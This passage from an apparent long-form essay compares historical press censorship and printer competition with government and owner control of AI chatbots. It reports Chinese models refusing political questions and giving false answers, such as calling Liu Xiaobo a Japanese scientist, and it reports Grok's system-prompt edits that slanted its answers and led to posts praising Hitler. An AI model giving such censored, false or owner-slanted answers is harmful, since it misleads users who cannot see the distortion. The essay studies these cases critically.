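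Drawing on research by the historian Daniele Macuglia, Palmer says that the same trial left inquisitors in Rome feeling a duty to find out whether the books they judged were true, so they repeated the experiments in them. By this account, they ran what was probably the best-equipped laboratory in seventeenth-century Europe, and Palmer jokes that they accidentally invented peer review. The comparison holds only in part, because an inquisitor could ban a book and put its author on trial, whereas a modern reviewer advises an editor, and a rejected author can try another journal.

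### Estimates of what the Index suppressed

Becker and colleagues matched the names on the Indexes to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each Index, they calculated how likely an author was to be printed in a given decade in each city within 500 kilometres of where the Index appeared. Like Dittmar, they used difference-in-differences, comparing how this likelihood changed for listed and unlisted authors after the Index appeared.

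| Index | Listed author's chance of being printed, before | Estimated fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| Portugal, 1547 | 0.6% | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | 1.4 |
| Spain, 1551 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5% | 0.5 (weak evidence) |

The chances are small because most authors never appeared in most cities, so the fall is more meaningful relative to the starting point. It was about two-thirds for Paris and half for Louvain. In Spain there was almost nothing left to suppress because the Inquisition had operated there since 1478. Listed and unlisted authors had followed similar paths before most of the lists appeared, which supports comparing them.

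The bans worked better locally. The Louvain list cut the chance by 2.5 percentage points within its own jurisdiction and by 1.0 outside it. The Paris lists also pushed printing to Lyon and other towns where Paris theologians had little power, and to the Netherlands. Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert (2022) report in *The unintended consequences of censorship* that German cities that defied the Index attracted more famous people. This evidence is weaker, because cities that ignored Rome probably had other attractions for scholars.

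Measuring the fall in the printing of existing authors misses the books that were never written. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, try to estimate that loss. They collected data on scholars at Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750. The median published scholar had 93 publications, counting later editions, in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749. In Britain and Ireland, the median rose from 77 to 137 between the same periods.

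They then built a mathematical model in which each generation of authors learns from the previous generation's books and works in either a conformist or a non-conformist field. When the Church removes non-conformist books, the next generation finds fewer good ideas in that field, and more of its talented people choose the conformist one. Modest censorship can therefore have a large effect over time. In the model, censoring 18% of non-conformist books cut the share of non-conformist authors from 52% to 29%. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher (which is not the same as 43% more publications). About half of that difference comes from scholars choosing safer subjects. Italy's economic decline had about a quarter as much effect as censorship.

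Blasutto and de la Croix compare the real Italy with a simulated one, so their result depends on how well the model describes the way scholars choose their work. Some of the damage they attribute to the Index probably came from other causes, such as the loss of trade and the plague. Their result still makes Palmer's claim about self-censorship more precise. If they are roughly right, the Church lost as much from scholars avoiding dangerous subjects as from the missing books.

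### Why Ottoman printing started late

In LeCun's version of the printing press comparison, the Ottoman Empire resisted the press. Muslims in Istanbul did not print books in Arabic script until the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. But Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew there in the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed.

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz found no good evidence for the usual story that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. She traced the story through European writers who repeated one another. The lack of documents doesn't prove there was no ban, but it would be odd for such a famous order to leave no trace in a state that kept such extensive records.

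Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin (2012) argue in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* that the Ottoman sultans restricted printing because they depended on religious scholars to tell the public that their rule was lawful, and mass printing would have weakened those scholars' hold on knowledge. In their account, the sultans adopted guns quickly because guns did not weaken any group that gave their rule legitimacy. By the eighteenth century the sultans relied more on local notables, so allowing the press posed less risk to their rule.

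Others think there was little market for printed books. Few people could read, and scribes were plentiful. Arabic letters also change shape according to their position in a word, so a printer needed several hundred different pieces of type. Ibrahim Müteferrika, who opened the first Muslim-run press, published only 17 titles before he died in the 1740s. The historian Orlin Sabev found that most of the copies had sold by then, so demand was not negligible.

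The terms of Müteferrika's permission partly support the political explanation. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III allowed him to print dictionaries and works on history and science, but no books on Islamic religion or law, and appointed scholars to check the texts. The market explanation better accounts for what happened next, because the press stood almost idle for decades after Müteferrika's death even though nobody had closed it.

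### Radio before and after the Nazis took it over

A radio station is much easier to control than a pamphlet shop. It needs a large transmitter that anyone can locate, and governments decide who may use each frequency. The German state already supervised broadcasting in the 1920s. From 1929, stations carried political news favouring the democratic government and kept the Nazis largely off the air. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before an election, and his party took over the whole system within days.

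Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) used the change to measure radio's effects in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*. Districts where many people owned radios differed from other districts in wealth and education, so a simple comparison would mislead. Instead, they calculated how strong a signal each district should have received, based on the transmitters' position and power and the hills in between. Similar districts could have quite different reception for reasons unrelated to politics.

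Before 1933, Nazi support grew more slowly in parts of Germany with better radio reception. In the campaign of early 1933, better reception helped the Nazis instead. Radio later helped them recruit party members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts had the strongest effect in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak.

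Germany's democratic government had built a radio system that the Nazis could take over and use without rebuilding it. They also promoted a cheap receiver and in 1939 made listening to foreign stations a crime.

### What Chinese censors remove from the internet

Millions of people publish on the internet through a much smaller number of platforms, online services that carry and rank what others post. The Chinese government holds the companies that run these platforms responsible for what their users say and punishes them if they fail to remove prohibited posts.

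Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, studied which posts Chinese internet companies deleted. Their program downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites soon after they appeared, then later checked which had been deleted. About 13% had. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies was about as likely to stay up as praise. Companies mainly deleted posts about events that could bring people together offline, whether the posts supported the government or not. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, they deleted posts about a rumour that salt protected against radiation, which had people rushing to buy it.

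In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, the three researchers wrote their own posts, submitted them to 100 sites and got similar results. Two-thirds of the sites held at least some posts for review before anyone could see them. This was a partial return to pre-publication licensing, with software making the first selection. The researchers also set up their own site and asked their software supplier how to stay out of trouble. The supplier recommended two or three human censors for every 50,000 users.

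The finding about criticism may not hold as widely as it first seemed. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) argued that many of the critical posts censors left up were responses to official requests for public comment, and that censors were less tolerant of other criticism. The data are also from 2011, and the government has since become stricter.

### China's rules for AI services

A censor can read a whole book before approving it, but cannot read all of a language model's answers in advance, because the model generates them in response to users. Chinese regulators therefore test samples of a model's output and also regulate its training data.

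Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe China's Interim Measures, rules that took effect on 15 August 2023. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce material that encourages subversion or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching it. By the regulator's count, 238 services registered in 2024. Under a technical standard from the same year, a service should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Developers must also reject a source of training text if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful.

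Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered topics that Chinese authorities are known to suppress, along with 30 less sensitive ones. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the questions in Chinese. BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%.

Some answers were worse than refusals because they left out key facts or got them wrong. This was true of about 22% of DeepSeek's responses, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

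Chinese companies' models might give such answers without any order from the state, because decades of censorship have removed many topics from the Chinese text they learn from. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. Refusals fell, but the gap between the languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four, came out before the rules took effect, although its university origins could also explain the difference. Regulation best explains this pattern, though Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that it caused the refusals. Their data end in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

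### State media in the training data

China's rules apply to services offered in China, but its government also affects what American models say. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with such news, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

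Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies that had spread elsewhere. A developer who blocked every official Chinese website would therefore still collect most of this material.

Companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models by giving them the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The state media phrases were therefore probably in the training data.

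To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, it gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy. A model that starts with so little Chinese is probably easier to shift than a commercial one, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but is a poor guide to its size.

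The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in English and Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into the same language, without knowing which language each had been written in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

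Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated this with newer models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The newer models also completed many more of the state media phrases. Of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

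Citizens of unfree countries may also write more favourably about their governments because they believe in them or fear punishment, and models would learn from that writing too. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers about the war in Ukraine change with the language of the question, in ways that resemble UN votes and public opinion, but it did not trace the differences to particular training texts. The Llama experiment is the best evidence that scripted news has an effect of its own.

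State media can end up in AI training data without anyone planning it. State outlets often publish free of charge, while many independent newspapers charge readers and try to keep AI companies out, so state text is easier to collect. But governments now have a reason to put their text there deliberately, and they have plenty of material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million state media articles. A newspaper reader can see who publishes the paper, but an AI model can repeat the same claims without naming the source, so the user has no reason to suspect where they came from.

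### The US government as a customer

The US Constitution prevents the government from licensing the press, and would probably prevent it from dictating a chatbot's opinions, but the government has more freedom over what it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a harmful ideology, which makes the order's own neutrality questionable.

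The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Companies can largely comply by supplying documents about how they build and test their models and giving users a way to report bad answers. They do not have to hand over the model's weights. An agency can cancel a contract if a company fails to comply.

This is closer to Plantin's prayer books than to the Stationers' searches, since a company that follows the rules gets access to a large customer and one that refuses can still sell to everyone else. The government's leverage seems limited, because the Defense Department's agreements with four leading AI companies in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, a small amount beside the billions those companies earn elsewhere. However, a company that sells much the same model to all its customers may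 find it simpler to change the model for everyone.

The neutrality principle covers only what developers do deliberately. A model that leans towards a foreign government because of its training data would not violate it, though it might violate the truth-seeking principle.

### Are data centres easier to police than presses?

In one sense, the most capable AI models are clearly easier for governments to control than printing presses were. Training them takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses, so a government can find the buildings and knows which companies run them. A printer could leave town before the officers came and start again elsewhere, but a data centre cannot move, and its owner has a lot to lose.

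Control over a chatbot service also takes effect much faster. An AI company can change its model's answers for every user in a day, whereas an inquisitor who wanted to change Gessner's encyclopedia had to have the words inked out of every copy. Chatbots are an exception to Palmer's view that authorities can never censor whatever moves information fastest. Printers could finish pamphlets and send them off before any official saw them, but a chatbot's filter acts before the user has read a word. Changes to a chatbot's answers are also harder to notice. Gessner's readers could see the black lines, but a chatbot user who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist sees what looks like an ordinary answer.

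Governments have less of an advantage in controlling AI once a model exists, because running it takes far less equipment than training it, and nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A state also has direct power only over data centres on its own territory, much as the theologians of Paris had little power in Lyon. China responded to this limit by blocking ChatGPT in 2023, so users there have to get round the block to use it.

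Most governments have no leading AI company to give orders to. They can block a foreign service, as the Church banned books from Wittenberg, or negotiate with its owner. They can also publish large amounts of free text in their own language for future models to train on. This tactic works best in languages that few other people write.

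## How the number of competing firms affects which ideas spread

If one printer refused a text, another might still print it, which helps explain why England's Star Chamber limited the number of master printers. In much of Europe, though, the number of printers in a town depended mainly on commercial conditions, and a town with five printers might be a day's ride from a town with one. Economists have compared such towns to find out whether competition changed what people could read.

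### What printers did when they had rivals

Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied printers across Europe between 1454 and 1600. They took nearly 300,000 editions from a catalogue of early printed books and pamphlets and used the printers' names to count the firms in each city. The details here come mostly from an earlier draft, Dittmar and Seabold (2017), *New Media and Market Structure*, so some figures may differ from the final ones.

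| European cities with printers | 1500 | 1525 | 1550 | 1575 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cities | 83 | 122 | 150 | 188 |
| Share with one firm | 42% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| Share with two firms | 19% | 16% | 21% | 17% |
| Share with three or four | 14% | 17% | 15% | 19% |
| Share with five or more | 24% | 21% | 20% | 23% |

When one more firm set up in a city, book prices there fell by 25%, according to an LSE article. Printers often agreed among themselves to limit competition. Where they could not, they tried to sell something their rivals didn't have, and after 1517 the obvious choice was Martin Luther's writings. In Basel, where most printers served the university with Latin texts, Adam Petri took over the local market in reforming works. Few printers seem to have acted from religious conviction. Johann Knappe of Erfurt, for example, published both Luther and the Pope's condemnation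 of him.

Competition also mattered because city councils mostly opposed the reformers at first. A council usually gave its official printing to one firm, which avoided printing Luther so as not to lose the contract. If that was the only firm in town, his work might not be printed there at all, but competing firms could print it without risking a council contract.

Dittmar and Seabold counted Protestant and Catholic publications by analysing the long titles common at the time. They measured which phrases each side favoured in the titles of 459 authors whose religion they knew ("sermon on the" was typically Protestant, "sacrament of the altar" typically Catholic), then used the pattern to classify the other authors. The method correctly classified 86% of the known authors.

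*Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015) compares 191 German-speaking cities. Those with at least two printers in the decade before Luther's protest produced about 265 more Protestant publications by 1554 than cities in the same region with one printer. The difference for Catholic publications was about three, which could easily be chance. The paper also finds that competition made the most difference where the city government had the least independence from a feudal lord.

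Towns with several printers may also have had more readers, or readers more open to reform. Dittmar and Seabold therefore studied unplanned changes in competition caused by printers' deaths. A master printer managed the workers, knew the authors and decided how many copies to make, and his heirs often struggled to replace him. His death also ended his agreements with other printers. In 1480 Nicolas Jenson and Johannes de Colonia, who had produced about a third of Venice's editions in the 1470s, formed a syndicate, which dissolved when both died within a year. According to *New media, competition and growth* (2015), firms that lost their owner printed much less, but new printers moved in and the city's total output rose.

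Using deaths in this way, Dittmar and Seabold estimate in the draft that each additional printer before 1517 led to 134 more Protestant publications and 56 more Catholic ones. Competition therefore appears to have increased religious printing on both sides. The Protestant advantage is less certain than the headline result suggests, because they cannot consistently rule out equal effects.

Another problem is that Dittmar and Seabold count every firm active at any time between 1508 and 1517, so a town where one printer died and another replaced him has two firms, even if only one was ever working at a time. Each printer's death was associated with almost exactly one more firm, which is what simple replacement would produce. Part of the effect may therefore come from new printers rather than from more printers. A newcomer without a council contract might have printed Luther even if he had no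 rival. However, Dittmar and Seabold found that the age of firms made no difference, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

If each printer has an 80% chance of refusing a risky pamphlet and decides independently, the chance that at least one of *n* printers accepts it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 20% with one printer, 36% with two and 67% with five. But if a shared factor, such as whether the authorities enforce a royal ban, decides for all the printers, the chance stays at 20% however many there are. Having more firms therefore protects unpopular ideas only to the extent that the firms make different decisions.

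### From the telegraph to radio networks

Printers competed mostly within their own town because books were expensive to move overland. In the nineteenth century one supplier could serve a whole country.

In 1846 a group of New York newspapers began sharing the cost of news sent by telegraph, an arrangement that became the Associated Press (AP). Twenty years later Western Union absorbed its last large competitors and controlled most American telegraph lines. It gave AP papers favourable rates, and they agreed not to support rival telegraph companies. AP members could also block competing newspapers in their own city from joining, until the Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 1945.

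Readers across the country therefore got much of their national news from one source, the AP. This news was not always partisan, because the AP sold to both Democratic and Republican papers and had a commercial reason to write reports that neither side would reject. But its managers could still favour a candidate. In the 1876 presidential election, its western agent, William Henry Smith, used his position to promote his friend Rutherford Hayes, who won narrowly.

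Industrial machinery had a less direct effect on newspapers. *The Linotype and the Invention of Mass Media* (Jarvis, 2026) describes the typesetting machine that the New York Tribune first used in 1886. As an operator typed, the machine assembled small moulds and filled them with molten metal to cast a whole line of type. It was four times as fast as setting type by hand. Before mechanisation, a typical daily paper had four to eight pages and sold no more than 4,000 copies. With the new machines, presses could print 10,000 copies of a sixteen-page paper in half an hour.

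Cheaper typesetting could have allowed more papers to start, and the number of American dailies did grow until about 1910. But Jarvis notes that publishers spent the savings on expansion, which made a competitive newspaper more expensive to run. Advertisers also preferred whichever paper in town had the most readers. Among American cities with a daily paper, the share with competing dailies fell from more than half in 1910 to about 4% in 1960.

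In the early 1920s, when American radio began, shops, churches, colleges and amateurs ran hundreds of small stations. A programme is expensive to make but cheap to send by telephone wire to another station, so networks that shared programmes had a large advantage. NBC started in 1926 and CBS in 1927. In 1928 the government reorganised the frequencies and gave the best ones to powerful commercial stations. By 1938 network stations were about half of all commercial stations and had nearly all the night-time transmitting power.

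### Do open media tend to close?

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, describes this pattern in *The Master Switch* (2010) as a cycle. Hobbyists and small firms develop a new medium that anyone can enter. Then a company offers a better product, gains control of the industry and closes it to others, until a new invention or the government breaks its hold. Wu's main examples are American telephones, radio, film and television, and he asks whether the internet will follow the same cycle.

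Sixteenth-century printing did not move toward monopoly. In Dittmar and Seabold's table, the share of cities with a single firm stayed between 40% and 46% for 75 years, and printers repeatedly failed to form lasting cartels. Type was expensive for one craftsman, but he could carry it to another town, and no printer owned the roads or fairs that the others needed. England did close its book trade to competition, but by royal charter, and the trade reopened when the licensing law lapsed in 1695.

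The web fits this pattern only in part. Google handles about nine in ten searches, and in 2024 an American judge ruled that it had illegally protected its monopoly. Facebook seemed equally secure after it bought Instagram and WhatsApp, but TikTok won a huge audience within a few years. In November 2025 another judge ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, was not a monopoly, partly because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. Anyone can still put up a website, though finding readers usually depends on a platform.

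Wu's cycle includes both closing and reopening, so it fits almost any history. The stricter claim that one firm or cartel comes to control every new medium within a few decades is false. The media that did close had large costs that a single national supplier could spread over more customers, and often a government that granted patents, frequencies or charters. Language models also have large costs of this kind, and whether they get similar government grants depends on laws that governments are now writing.

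### What an owner's slant does to an audience

Concentration matters more if owners can use a medium to change people's minds. In a 2017 paper, *Bias in Cable News*, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu measured how watching American cable news affects votes. People watch more of a channel with a low number because they come across it sooner, and each cable company's numbering depended largely on local history. People in similar towns therefore watched different amounts of Fox News for reasons unrelated to their politics. Where Fox's position led people to watch 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican share of the presidential vote was about 0.3 percentage points higher.

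Martin and Yurukoglu also estimated that without Fox, the Republican vote share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The larger figure depends on a model of how persuasion builds up over years, so the 0.3-point estimate is better evidence.

Fox might just have given conservative viewers what they wanted. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2010 that the politics of an American newspaper's readers explained much more of its slant than its owner did. In local television, however, ownership did affect coverage. Martin and Josh McCrain studied stations that the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same markets, these stations covered more national politics and less local politics, and their coverage moved to the right. They also lost a few viewers, so Sinclair was not just following its audience.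 Competition usually pushes owners towards their customers' views, but an owner willing to accept a small loss can resist it.

### How concentrated chatbots are

Estimates of chatbot market shares vary greatly. In June 2026, Hale reported that ChatGPT's share had fallen below half (*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (Momentic, 2026) puts it at 56.6%, based on web traffic estimates from the firm Similarweb. Graphite used Similarweb data on apps as well as websites and estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions in September (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

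| Chatbot | Share of web visits, February 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 56.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.6% | 24.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.4% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 3.5% |
| Grok (xAI) | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.3% | 0.7% |

Competition regulators often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and under the 2023 American merger guidelines a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. By Momentic's figures, the chatbot market scored about 6,040 in February 2025 and 3,970 in October 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which rose from 1.7 to 2.5. Graphite's estimate implies about 1.5. That is fewer than the number of printers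 in most towns where printers competed, although the web figures show it rising.

Neither count includes the AI summaries above Google's search results. Momentic's count also excludes Meta's assistant, which is built into its social apps, and large Chinese services such as Doubao. The ranking varies by country. For example, Gemini is slightly ahead of ChatGPT in Italy, and DeepSeek gets about a third of these visits in Russia.

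Few firms can afford to develop the most advanced AI models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training of models it released, and the rest went to experiments and other research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

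In the mid-1500s, a full set of printing equipment cost 4 to 10 years of a skilled worker's wages, according to Dittmar and Seabold's draft. If a skilled worker now earns $60,000 a year, a $300 million AI training run costs 5,000 years of wages. A craftsman with a backer could open a print shop, but starting a leading AI laboratory requires money from some of the richest investors in the world.

### When an owner changed a chatbot's politics

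The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Much of what happened involved its system prompt, the instructions a company puts before every conversation.

In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, when answering unrelated questions. The company again blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing its system prompts.

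In June, Musk complained that Grok was repeating the established media after it answered that right-wing political violence had been deadlier than left-wing violence. In early July, xAI changed Grok's instructions again, this time officially, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support. Within days, Grok was posting praise of Hitler on X, Musk's social network. The company deleted the posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised. Users then noticed that the next version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions.

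The New York Times tested several versions of Grok with 41 political questions written by NORC, a polling organisation at the University of Chicago. Between May and July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The owner's wishes clearly affected the answers, but not with much precision.

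Other companies also adjust their models' politics, usually with less controversy. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it had worked to correct this. A company can make such changes in post-training, without publishing instructions that outsiders could read.

Sinclair had to buy stations and change what their staff broadcast, whereas a developer can change a chatbot's answers in every city at once by editing its system prompt, and can reverse the change the same afternoon. The developer is limited mainly by the risk that users will leave, and the evidence that they do is weak. Grok had 2.6% of chatbot web visits in May 2025 and 2.4% that October, after its worst months. Fortune (2026) reported in early 2026 that Grok's share of the app market had risen to 15.2%, from 1.6% a year before. Users may have liked the changes,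 or may have been using Grok for reasons unrelated to politics.

Competition among chatbots also protects readers less than competition among printers did. A customer in Erfurt could see both Luther's pamphlets and the Pope's reply for sale. Someone who asks one chatbot a question gets one answer, and has no particular reason to suspect another would have answered differently.

### What happens to publishers' income

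Chatbots and search summaries rely on reporting that somebody else paid for. Publishers used to get readers in return when people clicked through from a search engine. The Pew Research Center studied about 69,000 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time. Summaries tend to appear for questions with short answers, which would attract fewer clicks anyway, so the summaries probably don't account for the whole gap. But in January 2026 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism reported that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites had fallen by about a third in a year.

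Chatbots replace little of the traffic that search engines send to websites. *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits* (locaihost_data, 2026), a blogger's analysis of Similarweb estimates, found that chatbots sent the thousand most popular sites 0.52% of their visits in September 2026, while unpaid search results sent 28 times as many.

Some publishers have sold licences instead. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles without permission, then in 2025 licensed its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1% of its revenue. AI companies can negotiate with a few dozen large publishers far more easily than with thousands of small ones. A local paper may lose its search traffic and never receive an offer, so licensing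 could leave fewer independent sources for chatbots to draw on.

The largest copyright settlement came from a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the company could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The payment was for the piracy, so it gives authors no continuing income from AI. It also affects competition, because a payment that size would have put most small developers out of business. A newcomer could avoid that liability by buying books and scanning them, as Anthropic later did, but that also costs money.

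### Copying a rival's model

Just as printers reprinted Luther's pamphlets, AI developers can copy their rivals through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. In the original form, the smaller model learns to match the larger one's probabilities. The larger model might continue "Gutenberg lived in" with "Mainz" at 0.7 and "Strasbourg", where he also lived, at 0.2. From this one example, the smaller model learns that both are possible and which is more likely. Companies that sell access to a model usually provide the text without the probabilities, so an outsider has to collect and train on a very large number of answers.

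On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November, said Chinese officials had defended it in talks as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

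Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI suggest another reason followers can keep up. If about 90% of the spending goes on experiments and other research, a competitor that knows which experiments worked can skip much of it, whether or not it copies any answers. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they could hardly have matched that spending.

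### Open-weight models as independent presses

Several of the accused companies release open-weight models. These are the AI industry's closest equivalent to many independent print shops, because the developer cannot change the answers of copies that other people run.

Open-weight models are close in quality to the best closed models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates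 a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete.

| Measure | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lags are probably longer, because AI companies have stronger models that they have not released, and developers may tune their models for well-known public tests. Even so, a six-month-old model is good enough for most writing and most questions about politics. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, but that recent open-weight models can do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic built its business.

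Users of an open-weight model can change how it answers, much as owners of a print shop could choose what to print. Users of a closed chatbot can't retrain it in this way. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, avoided many subjects that the Chinese government censors. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity trained it further on about 40,000 questions covering some 300 of those subjects, and published a version that would discuss them, called R1 1776.

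The comparison is weaker when it comes to who builds the models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter handles only a small part of all AI use, but the ranking shows where the best open models come from. Developers under one government's rules are likely to refuse the same political questions, so additional firms would add little variety, as with the five printers under a royal ban. If several of their models also learned from the same American models, they may share those models' habits on other subjects.

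Users can train biases out of an open model only if they know about them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Perplexity knew which subjects to work on because China's censorship is well known, but a less familiar bias could stay in every copy of a model.

Running the models is also harder than downloading them. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below. In its survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the open ones were 12 percentage points less likely to end up in a finished product. Developers most often blamed the cost of computing, followed by worries about security and privacy. Most users will never run a model themselves, so in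 practice the equivalent of independent presses is the many hosting companies and software firms, which can choose different models and instructions.

The supply of new open-weight models depends on a few companies that could stop publishing them. Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of these models, but in Epoch AI's data its Muse Spark model of April 2026 is available only through Meta's own service. Other companies have moved toward open models, including Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December. Mozilla reports that officials in Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not remove the copies people already have, but those copies would become outdated faster than a press did. A press built in 1460 could still print a book written in 1560, whereas a model from 2026 has no information about 2027 unless someone gives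 it newer text or connects it to a search engine.

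## Why AI models favour common ideas in their training data, and when they do not

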